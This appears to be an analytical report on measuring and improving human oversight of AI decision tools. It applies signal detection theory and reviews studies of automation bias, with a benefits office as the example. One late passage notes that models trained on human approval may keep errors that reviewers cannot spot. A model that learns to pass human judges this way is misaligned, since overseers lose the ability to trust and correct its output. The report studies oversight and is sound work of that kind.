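The theory assumes that every output gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that it is wrong. Wrong outputs give more evidence on average, but some sound outputs look more suspicious than some wrong ones. For example, the three correctly reported payments looked more suspicious than the false "20 hours a week". The reviewer rejects an output when the evidence exceeds a threshold, and the criterion (c) is where the reviewer sets that threshold. Sensitivity (d′, or "d-prime") is the distance between the average evidence from wrong outputs and the average from sound ones.

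d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

H, the hit rate, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and FA, the false-alarm rate, is the share of sound outputs she rejects. The function z, which any spreadsheet can calculate, converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

Beth's hit rate is 16/20 = 0.80 and her false-alarm rate is 18/180 = 0.10. This gives:

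d′ = 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12

c = −½(0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22

A d′ of 0 means the reviewer rejects wrong and sound outputs equally often, which is no better than chance. A positive c means she needs fairly strong evidence to reject an output, and a negative c means she rejects outputs readily.

Two more caseworkers show why both numbers are needed. Carl catches 16 errors, the same as Beth, but he also rejects 72 sound summaries. Dora rejects 3 sound summaries but catches only 10 errors.

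| | Adam | Beth | Carl | Dora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, of 20 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 10 |
| Sound summaries rejected, of 180 | 0 | 18 | 72 | 3 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 89% | 62% | 93.5% |
| Override rate | 0% | 17% | 44% | 6.5% |
| d′ | Undefined | 2.12 | 1.09 | 2.13 |
| c | Undefined | 0.22 | −0.29 | 1.06 |

Peh and colleagues warn that a test which scores only the errors caught rewards suspicion. An office that used such a test would rank Beth and Carl equally, though Carl sends back four times as many correct summaries.

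Like simple versions of the theory, the formulas treat the evidence for both kinds of case as normally distributed with the same spread (*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*). AI errors may well violate this assumption, since some are glaring and others nearly invisible. If they do, d′ changes somewhat with the threshold, and it would be wise not to read much into small differences between two people.

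### What the numbers imply for training

Carl needs to get better at telling wrong summaries from sound ones. Asking him to reject fewer summaries would not be enough, because if he cut his false alarms to Beth's 10% with his present d′, he would catch only eight or nine of the 20 errors. He may need practice comparing summaries with payslips, or he may not know the benefit rules well enough to see which statements matter.

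The problem may also be something other than Carl's ability. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as looking for cues until together they justify stepping in, such as a violation of the field's rules, a low confidence estimate or a mismatch with an outside benchmark. If Carl's screen shows the summary but takes five clicks to open the contract, his d′ will be low however well he reads contracts. The office should have someone like Beth work at his desk before it sends him on a course.

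Dora distinguishes correct outputs from errors as well as Beth does, but she still lets half the errors through. She may not realise how much a missed error harms a claimant, or she may be avoiding the written explanation that the office requires only when she overrides the tool. The remedy is to explain the harm to her and change the rule before any further practice at finding errors.

Knowledge alone may not change a person's threshold for answering yes. In an online experiment reported in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), people who received AI recommendations were about as accurate as people without them but needed less evidence to answer yes. Their knowledge of the task predicted d′ (sensitivity) but not c (the threshold). The signal in that study was a theme hidden among 16 words, so d′ measures skill at detecting the theme rather than at catching the AI's mistakes.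 Comparing d′ values across studies therefore requires checking what each study counted as a hit.

### Where the threshold should be

Neither Beth's nor Dora's threshold is correct in itself. The best one depends on how common errors are and on what each kind of mistake costs. Peh and colleagues give the standard formula:

β* = [P(sound) / P(wrong)] × [(V_CA + C_FA) / (V_H + C_M)]

The first bracket is the odds that an output is sound. In the second, V_CA and V_H are the values of a correct acceptance and a hit, and C_FA and C_M are the costs of a false alarm and a miss. The reviewer should reject an output when the evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a sound one. To convert this into a criterion, one divides its natural logarithm by d′, a formula that *Atomoxetine modulates the relationship between perceptual abilities and response bias* applies to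 monkeys in a detection task:

c* = ln(β*) / d′

The table shows the best threshold for someone with Beth's d′ of 2.12. For simplicity, the calculation considers only how bad mistakes are and gives no extra value to correct decisions.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | β* | Best c | Errors caught | Sound outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 9 | 1.03 | 51% | 2% |
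| 10% | 9 | 1 | 0 | 86% | 14% |
| 10% | 20 | 0.45 | −0.38 | 92% | 25% |
| 2% | 9 | 5.4 | 0.80 | 60% | 3% |

If a miss is only as bad as a false alarm, Dora's threshold is almost exactly right, even though she misses half the errors. Beth's threshold is best if a miss is between five and six times as bad as a false alarm. With the rent tool, a false alarm means a caseworker has to reread a file, while a miss can cost someone her rent, so Beth's threshold looks more sensible and may be too high.

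Pharmacies face a similar imbalance between false alarms and misses. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* describes AI systems that check pills, for which a false alarm may be a minor disruption but a miss could lead to a patient receiving the wrong medicine. The paper therefore favours a system that flags pills readily. Its advice concerns the AI's threshold for flagging a pill, but the same reasoning applies to a person's threshold.

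Deciding how many needless checks are acceptable to prevent one missed error is a value judgement, and the office should make it rather than individual caseworkers. Otherwise, each caseworker will choose their own threshold, and two claimants with identical files may be treated differently.

The formula puts Carl's best threshold at about 2.0 if misses and false alarms are equally harmful. At that threshold, he would catch 7% of the errors. A reviewer who can barely tell good summaries from bad ones does the least harm by accepting nearly all of them. So a caseworker who approves almost everything may be lazy, or he may have judged correctly that his objections are unreliable. Managers should know his d′ before they accuse him of automation bias.

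### When errors are rare

In the last row of the table, only 2% of outputs are wrong. Beth's skill is unchanged and a miss is still nine times as bad as a false alarm, but she should now catch 60% of the errors instead of 86%. So as a tool improves, a sensible reviewer lets through a larger share of its remaining errors.

People watching for rare events notice fewer of them as time goes on, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that a falling detection rate has two possible causes. If sensitivity drops, hits become rarer and false alarms more frequent. If people start to demand more evidence before reporting an event, hits and false alarms both become rarer. The change in false alarms therefore distinguishes the two causes, unless there were hardly any to begin with, because a rate close to zero cannot fall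 much further. Suppose a caseworker catches fewer errors after lunch but rejects no sound summaries in either the morning or the afternoon. The office cannot tell from this whether he is tired or has become more trusting, and a break would help only with tiredness.

Rare errors also make d′ imprecise. Beth caught 16 errors out of 20, so her true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. Even if the office knew her false-alarm rate exactly, her d′ could lie between 1.5 and 2.7. If only 1% of summaries were wrong, she would have to review 2,000 of them to meet 20 errors, which would take fifty working days at forty claims a day. Somebody else would also have to check all 2,000. Testers therefore usually plant errors. But people may adjust their threshold to the number of errors they expect, so a caseworker's c in a test full of errors may differ from her c in ordinary work.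 In theory, her d′ should differ less between the two.

Tests with few outputs often produce hit or false-alarm rates of exactly 0 or 1, for which z is infinite. Peh and colleagues use the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of wrong outputs and to the number of sound outputs, before the rates are calculated. Someone who catches all four errors then gets a hit rate of 4.5/5 = 0.9. Peh and colleagues also advise estimating sensitivity across several test items.

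The correction can mislead when sound outputs greatly outnumber wrong ones. Adam never rejected anything, yet his corrected hit rate is 0.5/21, or 0.024, and his corrected false-alarm rate is 0.5/181, or 0.003, which gives him a d′ of 0.79. This happens because the additions distort the smaller group more. Making them proportional to the size of each group removes the problem. Adding 0.1 to his hits and 0.9 to his false alarms, and twice those amounts to the respective totals, makes both rates 0.005 and his d′ 0. Looking at the raw counts first is simpler still.

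### Inaccurate and unfair outputs

An overseer also has to notice when a tool is unfair. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use "error" for both inaccurate and unfair outputs and apply signal detection theory to both. They consider inaccuracy the straightforward case, because an output can be checked against facts, such as whether the payslips show 20 hours. For unfairness, somebody must first choose a standard of fairness, since without one nobody can tell which of the overseer's rejections are hits and which are false alarms.

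The choice of fairness standard can reverse a result. Suppose one standard requires equal selection rates for men and women, and another requires equal treatment of equally qualified applicants. An overseer who follows the second will accept some lists that are unfair under the first. If she were tested against the first, she would appear to have poor sensitivity even though she had only applied a different standard.

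Some unfairness is visible in a single case, for instance when a summary calls a claimant evasive because she needed an interpreter. Unfairness between groups is usually visible only in selection rates across many applicants, so finding it is a job for the people who monitor the tool over many cases.

Even a whole batch may be too small to show whether a tool treats groups alike. In the hiring example from *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, selecting three of ten women and four of ten men broke the provider's 80% rule. But any split of seven invitations between these groups would break it, since the closest possible is four to three. Selecting 60 of 200 women and 80 of 200 men would give the same rates but much stronger evidence of unequal treatment, because a gap that large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time if the tool treated both groups alike.

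This makes an overseer's judgement of group fairness very hard to test. Each batch gives the overseer only one chance to be right or wrong, so a recruiter who has seen 2,000 applicants in batches of 20 has had 100 chances, most of them too noisy to be much use.

### Measures of reliance

Many researchers study oversight as advice-taking: a person decides, sees the AI's recommendation, and decides again. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a measure with two parts for this situation. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas, which in words are:

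- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR):** of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR):** of the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Suppose Beth makes 100 yes-or-no decisions about eligibility this way. In 25 of them, her first answer is wrong and the tool's is right. She switches to the tool's answer in 15 of those, so her RAIR is 60%. In another 10, her first answer is right and the tool's is wrong. She keeps her answer in 8 of those, so her RSR is 80%.

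The measure is valuable because it counts both kinds of mistake and excludes agreement that the advice did not cause. But it leaves out the other 65 decisions, in which Beth and the tool gave the same answer from the start. Some of those shared answers may be wrong, and without a disagreement nobody is prompted to check them. The method also requires a first decision made without the AI, which a caseworker never makes if he is given a summary to save him from reading sixty pages.

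Each half of the measure also depends on how readily the reviewer follows the AI. A person who always follows it gets 100% for RAIR and 0% for RSR, and a person who never does gets the reverse. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR and lowered RSR, which looks more like greater willingness to follow the AI than a better ability to tell when it is right.

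*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found across ten datasets that people who disagreed with an AI adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own 80% of the time when it was wrong. They therefore rejected 66% of the correct advice that contradicted them, so the 80% mostly reflects sticking to their first answer rather than good judgement. In signal detection theory, if rejecting wrong advice is a hit and rejecting correct advice is a false alarm, these rates give a d′ of only about 0.43. This figure is rough, since it pools many people and tasks.

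Some studies combine everything into one score, which has the same problem as accuracy. When most advice is right, people can raise the score just by accepting more of it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The paper cautions that this does not show people got better at telling right advice from wrong. They overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7% of the time) as without (40.0%).

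Researchers have not agreed on a single measure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found the concepts and metrics still fragmented. They argue against using trust ratings as a substitute, because people may trust a system highly only because it agrees with them, or distrust it but have to use it anyway. Twenty of the studies tested novices and only two tested people who knew the field or the AI, so employers have few results from trained staff for comparison.

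### Calibrated confidence

Accepting or rejecting a summary shows only roughly how reliable a caseworker thinks it is, so the office could instead ask her how likely it is to be wrong. She is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the summaries she gives a 30% chance of being wrong turn out to be wrong. The office could use these estimates to send doubtful summaries to a second reader.

The Brier score is a common way to score such estimates. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, which is coded as 1 for a wrong summary and 0 for a sound one, so lower scores are better. Adam could say "10%" every time without reading anything. Since 10% of the summaries are wrong, he would be perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.090.

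Beth rejected 34 summaries, of which 16 (47%) were wrong, and accepted 166, of which 4 (about 2%) were wrong. If she gave those percentages as her estimates, her Brier score would be 0.062, clearly better than Adam's. If she instead said 95% for every summary she rejected and 2% for the rest, her score would be 0.101, which is worse than Adam's, even though she had picked out the same summaries. Calibration alone therefore does not show whether someone can find errors, and a single Brier score mixes that skill with knowing how sure to be. It makes sense to report discrimination and calibration separately.

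Beth's 47% means that about half of her objections fail, but her manager should not conclude that she is bad at her job, because low base rates affect a skilled reviewer's objections just as they affect the tool's flags.

Confidence ratings do not show what a person will do. Someone may put the risk of an error in a summary at 60% and still approve it because the workday is ending.

### Cases with no agreed right answer

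All these measures require knowing the correct answers. *Using machine bias to measure human bias* (2024) notes that researchers can rarely compare people's decisions with the correct ones, because reliable labels are scarce.

A slightly faulty key can make a reviewer's judgement look much less reliable than it is. Suppose the office's experts mislabel 5% of the 200 summaries, marking one wrong summary as sound and nine sound ones as wrong, so that the key lists 28 errors. If Beth rejected the mislabelled summaries at her usual rates for wrong and sound ones, she will have rejected 16 of those 28 and 18 of the 172 marked as sound. Her d′ falls from 2.12 to 1.44, although her decisions are the same. The drop is large because real errors are rare, so the nine sound summaries marked as wrong make up about a third of the listed errors.

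In other cases there is no fact to check the decision against. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* notes that the only way to assess the outcome of a legal procedure is another legal procedure. If a tribunal overturns the caseworker's refusal, that does not prove that any competent caseworker would have seen the mistake. The office could ask five experienced colleagues to decide the same claim and use the majority answer. This would measure agreement with colleagues, which is useful but should not be called accuracy. If the five split three to two, the office should leave the claim out of the test, or markers should accept either answer.

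A better approach for many claims is to separate the parts that have a right answer from the parts that do not. The office can calculate d′ for matters of fact, such as whether the warehouse worker works 11 hours or 20. Whether her account of the loan is believable is partly a matter of judgement, so there the office can examine the caseworker's reasons by checking whether he read the phone note, considered the sister's explanation and applied the correct rule.

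A caseworker should give reasons even when he agrees with the tool. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), which deals with personal and moral advice, cites research showing that people who agree with an AI's conclusion may look less closely at its reasoning. A caseworker who already doubts a claimant may accept a bad argument for refusing the claim.

The office can also test consistency without an answer key. It can give a caseworker the same file twice, some weeks apart, or change a detail that should not matter, such as the claimant's name. If his decision changes, something is wrong with his judgement, even if nobody can say which decision was right. A caseworker who passes may still be making the same mistake every time.

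## What experiments show about judgement and training

Few experiments on oversight report d′ or c. Researchers usually give people cases along with an AI's advice, count the correct answers, and compare the total with the scores of people alone and the AI alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 on Hedges' g, which measures differences in standard deviations. But they did worse, by 0.23, than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

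The effect of combining people with AI depended largely on which performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who kept the screen design and the AI's accuracy the same across tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73% accurate, people alone were 55% accurate, and people who saw the AI's answer were 69% accurate. In identifying birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people alone were 81% accurate and people with the AI were 90% accurate.

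Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. If so, job knowledge may improve an overseer's judgement more than a course on AI would. This is only a hypothesis, because the hotel-review and bird tasks differ in more than how good people were at them.

### How often people miss an AI's mistakes

Researchers often plant errors to study error detection directly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists. Very experienced radiologists did much better,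 but their share still fell from 82% to 46%.

Labelling advice as AI-generated can make people less likely to correct it. Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) describes research on teachers who reviewed grades, published in June 2026 as *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* According to PsyPost, teachers tended to leave an unduly harsh grade uncorrected when they believed an AI had given it, but were more willing to raise the same grade when it came from a human colleague. The "grading fairness gap", as the researchers call it, was 22% larger for the harsh AI grades. The label made no difference when grades were too generous. If benefits staff behave like these teachers, a caseworker may defer to the tool most when its score counts against the claimant.

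People also ignore good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians a language model and left others with their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that among the 50 participants, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

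Gaube and colleagues cite work by Tobias Rieger and colleagues (2025) on highly reliable decision aids as evidence that overseers both miss wrong outputs and introduce errors of their own.

### Whether overseers correct discrimination

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, tested whether human overseers would correct an unfair tool. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from a generic AI that discriminated, and others from an AI designed to be fair. In a conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased.

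The overseers therefore did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. With the fair AI, their decisions showed less gender bias but no less bias by nationality. According to the European Commission's report on the experiment, the overseers' own biases still affected their choices. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

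This result reflects less badly on the individual overseers than it seems to. A recruiter with a short list of candidates had little chance of noticing which of the two AI tools she was using. Recruiters accepted recommendations from both tools equally often, but this does not prove that they would miss an openly unfair one. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness, and the report recommends guidance on when to override the AI. A course on detecting bias would not have told them whether their employer wanted them to act on it.

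### Courses on AI

In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan took part in a randomised trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

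Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given recommendations with planted errors in three cases scored 73.3%. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, the drop there was about twice as large.

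The researchers attribute the loss to automation bias, but some of it probably came from having less help. A physician who ignored every flawed recommendation would still have scored lower than a colleague who received good ones. Separating the two effects would require a third group working without AI.

The trial also had no untrained group, so the course may have prevented a much larger loss or done nothing. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* has the same limitation, because all 60 physicians in the trial had received AI training. An employer can conclude that staff can still be misled by bad advice after a 20-hour course. These trials do not show whether such a course improves sensitivity, makes people more suspicious or has any lasting effect.

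People may not apply even a clear explanation of what a tool does when they judge its performance. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025), participants watched a video explaining that an AI could only detect people near railway tracks and could not assess danger. They then rated how well it had done its job. Where the people stood relative to the tracks influenced the ratings most, although the AI could not take this into account.

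### Practice with feedback

People may need to find out when they were wrong. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students, using AI improved the diagnoses of 65 students and worsened those of 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did, so they apparently noticed that it had changed their minds, but not whether it had made their diagnoses better or worse.

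In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that most human–AI experiments give people no chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback. Only ten papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case.

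Without feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.17), while with feedback they did slightly better (g = 0.12). The difference is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.69. It was larger when people received explanations (g = −0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it). Explanations are presumably more useful to people who can find out whether such explanations tend to be right.

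This is a good reason to try feedback, but weak evidence that it works. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may differ from the others in other ways. The scores also measure overall performance, not sensitivity. In three studies with data for each case, participants learned to side with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals to learn from. A person could do that by accepting more advice in general, without getting better at recognising bad advice.

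Benk and Miller measured sensitivity (d′). Their 290 participants judged ten word puzzles with feedback and then ten without. Sensitivity was higher in the second set in every group, whether or not participants had AI help. Practice may have improved it, but nobody practised without feedback, so the experiment doesn't show how much the feedback contributed. The median participant finished in 35 minutes, so the result is also weak evidence of lasting skill.

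Feedback is scarce in a benefits office. If the caseworker wrongly accepts a summary, he may learn of the mistake months later on appeal, or never. The office would have to create practice material from old files whose correct answers it had already established.

### Warnings

A warning is much cheaper than a training course. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested several warnings in a simulated medical task. In the first experiment, 175 students classified tissue samples as healthy or diseased by whether dark or light cells predominated. The AI was wrong on 10 of 60 samples, always those with 40% dark and 60% light cells. Before starting, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. All three groups then classified further samples without the AI.

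Samples with 60% dark and 40% light cells are a useful comparison because they should be about as hard to classify, but the AI classified them correctly.

| What participants read | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors on similar samples where the AI was right | Later errors on the first kind, without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 5% | 19% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 6% | 13% |
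| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |

The warned students were readier to reject advice, and they also seem to have been somewhat better at choosing which advice to reject. By rough estimates from these averages, d′ (sensitivity) rises from about 2.2 in the group that read nothing to 2.6 in the group that read "20% wrong", and c (response criterion) falls from about 0.5 to 0.2. Individual students varied widely, so the gain in sensitivity is tentative.

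The warning had a statistically significant advantage over no information only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase, when the uninformed students increasingly followed the AI's mistakes while the warned students remained cautious. The two wordings did not differ significantly in effect. The groups also did not differ significantly once the AI was turned off, so the experiment does not establish even a short-lived benefit after AI use ends.

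The uninformed students estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, which was closer to the true figure of 17% than the other two groups' estimates. They evidently noticed that it made mistakes but still followed many of them.

In a later experiment, Vicente and Matute included a group that never had help from AI. A general warning somewhat reduced errors among people who had AI help, but they still made more errors than the group without it.

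### Changing the task

An employer can also leave the overseer's skills as they are and change how the AI's answer reaches him.

People can decide before they see the AI's answer, so that it cannot anchor their own. But people who have already settled on an answer are reluctant to change it, even when the AI's advice is right. Deciding first also defeats the purpose of a summary, because people must read the source material anyway. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but working with the AI was not clearly better than using the AI alone.

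Explanations are meant to expose bad reasoning, but they fail when the reader cannot check the reasons or is persuaded by wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations on average. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues that *AI Consilium* also describes, biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. In Benk and Miller's experiment, recommendations lowered people's threshold for answering yes, and did so most when they came with an explanation.

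Benk and Miller also tested a tool that let people explore the evidence and its uncertainties without recommending an answer. Participants kept about the same threshold as people without AI. They took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those who got a plain recommendation, and were no more accurate overall. The tool may suit an office that worries about staff becoming more inclined to suspect claimants, if it has the time.

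Displaying an AI tool's uncertainty shows people which outputs to check closely. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In the study, 72 AI-trained physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a numerical rating. Three language models from different families produced the rating. According to the abstract, the physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

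The traffic light probably helped more than the benchmark figure, which was the same for every case, but the trial did not test them separately. The light gives physicians information about which recommendations are wrong, so it can help them tell good recommendations from bad ones while it is on the screen, but they would not necessarily catch more errors without it. Testing with planted errors also favours the light, because other models were not especially likely to make the same errors. If several models misread an unusual case in the same way, the light will be green even though the recommendation is wrong.

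A tool can also withhold its answer when it is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, in which people miss a condition that is present. People may take a withheld answer as a sign that nothing is wrong.

### Combining independent judgements

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues propose not giving advice at all. A person and the AI each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. If both people are right with probability h and the AI with probability a, and their mistakes are independent, the arrangement is right with probability:

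h·a + h·(1 − a)·h + (1 − h)·a·h

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the person is right, and where only the AI is right. In the last two cases, the result is correct only if the second person is also right. If people are right 80% of the time and the AI is right 85% of the time, the result is correct 91% of the time, which is better than either alone.

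The researchers simulated the arrangement by recombining about 41,800 decisions from ten existing datasets, covering subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and predictions of rearrest. The arrangement was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice in every dataset, and by 4.45 percentage points when the datasets were pooled. The least accurate third of people gained most, about 8 points, but even the most accurate third gained about 2.

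This arrangement works because the second person, who breaks the tie, has no earlier answer to defend. When the AI was right and the first person disagreed, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time, about twice the rate at which people accepted correct advice after making their own decision. Under this arrangement, staff need to be able to decide the case themselves, but they don't need to be able to judge advice.

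However, when the AI was wrong, the arrangement was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. An office that mainly wants to prevent serious errors by the tool might reasonably prefer ordinary advice, even if overall accuracy is somewhat lower.

The method also requires a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and it fails when people do little better than chance. On the fake hotel reviews, where people were right 51% of the time, some forms of explained advice did better. A caseworker and a tool could independently assess whether a claim looks irregular, but the method does not suit a written summary, which has no single answer to compare.

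### From experiments to an office

Professionals can have these problems too, as the radiologists, teachers and recruiters showed. Across 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference in overall performance between types of participant. That is reassuring about using students and online volunteers in research, but it does not show whether these groups catch errors as often as others do.

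The age of the models matters more. The meta-analysis includes studies only up to mid-2023, and newer models have since surpassed the one physicians used in the 2026 trial. The tendency to defer to advice probably outlasts any particular model, since Dratsch and colleagues found it in people given suggestions that did not come from an AI. But how often deference does harm depends on how often the advice is wrong, which changes with every release.

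Planted errors are also far more common than real ones should be, affecting half of the recommendations in the physician trials and 30% of the later mammograms. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists worked with a model's real mistakes. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%. In 12 observations, or 0.2%, the pathologist's result met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer.

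That is a small risk overall, and improvements outnumbered losses, but there were still 12 harmful adoptions for 120 wrong predictions, or one in ten. Planted errors can therefore show whether people are vulnerable to bad advice, but employers should not use the percentages to predict how many cases will go wrong.

Most studies also leave out much of the job. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on diagnosis with language models comes from fixed written cases and structured tasks. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually measured short-term task performance instead of patient outcomes. A caseworker who is interrupted during his fortieth claim of the day may do worse than the participants in these studies, though he may also do better because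 he knows his tool and can phone the claimant.

### When the tool is better than its reviewer

As tools improve, human review can start to do net harm. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations about eligibility and 50 are wrong. A caseworker overrides 30 of the wrong ones, but also 38 of the 950 right ones, which raises the number of errors from 50 to 58. The problem is that he overrides too readily for a tool this good, not that his sensitivity is poor, since his d′ of 2.0 is almost as high as Beth's.

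If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, at his best threshold he would correct about 16 errors and introduce about 6, leaving 40, so review would help only a little. If wrongly refusing a claim is much worse than wrongly granting one, the office should weigh errors by their seriousness instead of counting them. Rejecting a summary is less risky than overriding a decision, because someone normally then looks at the file again.

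In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that as AI advances, the gap will widen between what AI systems could achieve and what people achieve with them. On this view, an office with an excellent tool should stop its caseworkers from overriding it.

A reviewer who is less accurate than an AI tool can improve on the tool's results if the two make different mistakes. In the tiebreak arrangement, two people overrule the AI if they independently disagree with it. By the formula above, this improves on a tool that is right 95% of the time if each person is right more than about 81% of the time. If the tool is right 99% of the time, each person must be right more than about 91% of the time.

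These figures assume that mistakes are independent, but in practice they often are not, because people and machines tend to find the same cases difficult. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, the tiebreaker was right 71% of the time when the AI was right and the first person wrong, but only 47% of the time when the first person was right and the AI wrong. If mistakes were independent, the two percentages would be the same.

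Some evidence suggests that people catch different kinds of errors than AI agents do. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) recorded who found which mistakes when a person ran three X-ray experiments with a team of AI agents. The person caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that the subordinate agents had introduced, not counting any that nobody noticed. The agents often found problems by reading code and logs, whereas the person checked whether the results made physical and scientific sense.

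*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which is about AI-generated safety research, gives a reason to expect the opposite. Developers train models on human feedback, which rewards work that looks right to human judges, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones people do not spot. If the supplier trained its model on caseworkers' approvals, benefit summaries could likewise lose their obvious mistakes but keep plausible ones, such as "20 hours a week".

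That argument is persuasive for errors a reviewer could find only by reading the output. It applies much less to errors caused by missing information, such as the contents of Wednesday's letter. A caseworker can correct those errors even if he reads contracts less accurately than the model. The office should therefore let the tool compare documents and have the caseworker concentrate on information the tool was not given.

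Few experiments have tested such a division of labour. Only three in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. On average the combination did slightly better than either alone (g = 0.22), but the 95% interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a clear loss or a large gain.

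## Knowing what one is accountable for

If the tool compares documents and the caseworker is supposed to look for information the tool lacked, he has to know that this is his job. Responsibility as a competence means knowing four things, and a person may be right about only some of them.

| What the caseworker needs to know | Right answer in the rent office | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Which decisions are his | He decides the claim, whatever the score. The fraud unit decides whether to investigate | He thinks a score above 80 means the office has already refused |
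| What standard of checking the office expects | He opens the source of every figure that affects the payment | He reads the summary and looks for anything odd |
| To whom he answers | His team leader can ask for his reasons, and the office owes the claimant an explanation based on them | He thinks the supplier answers for the summary, so he need not explain it |
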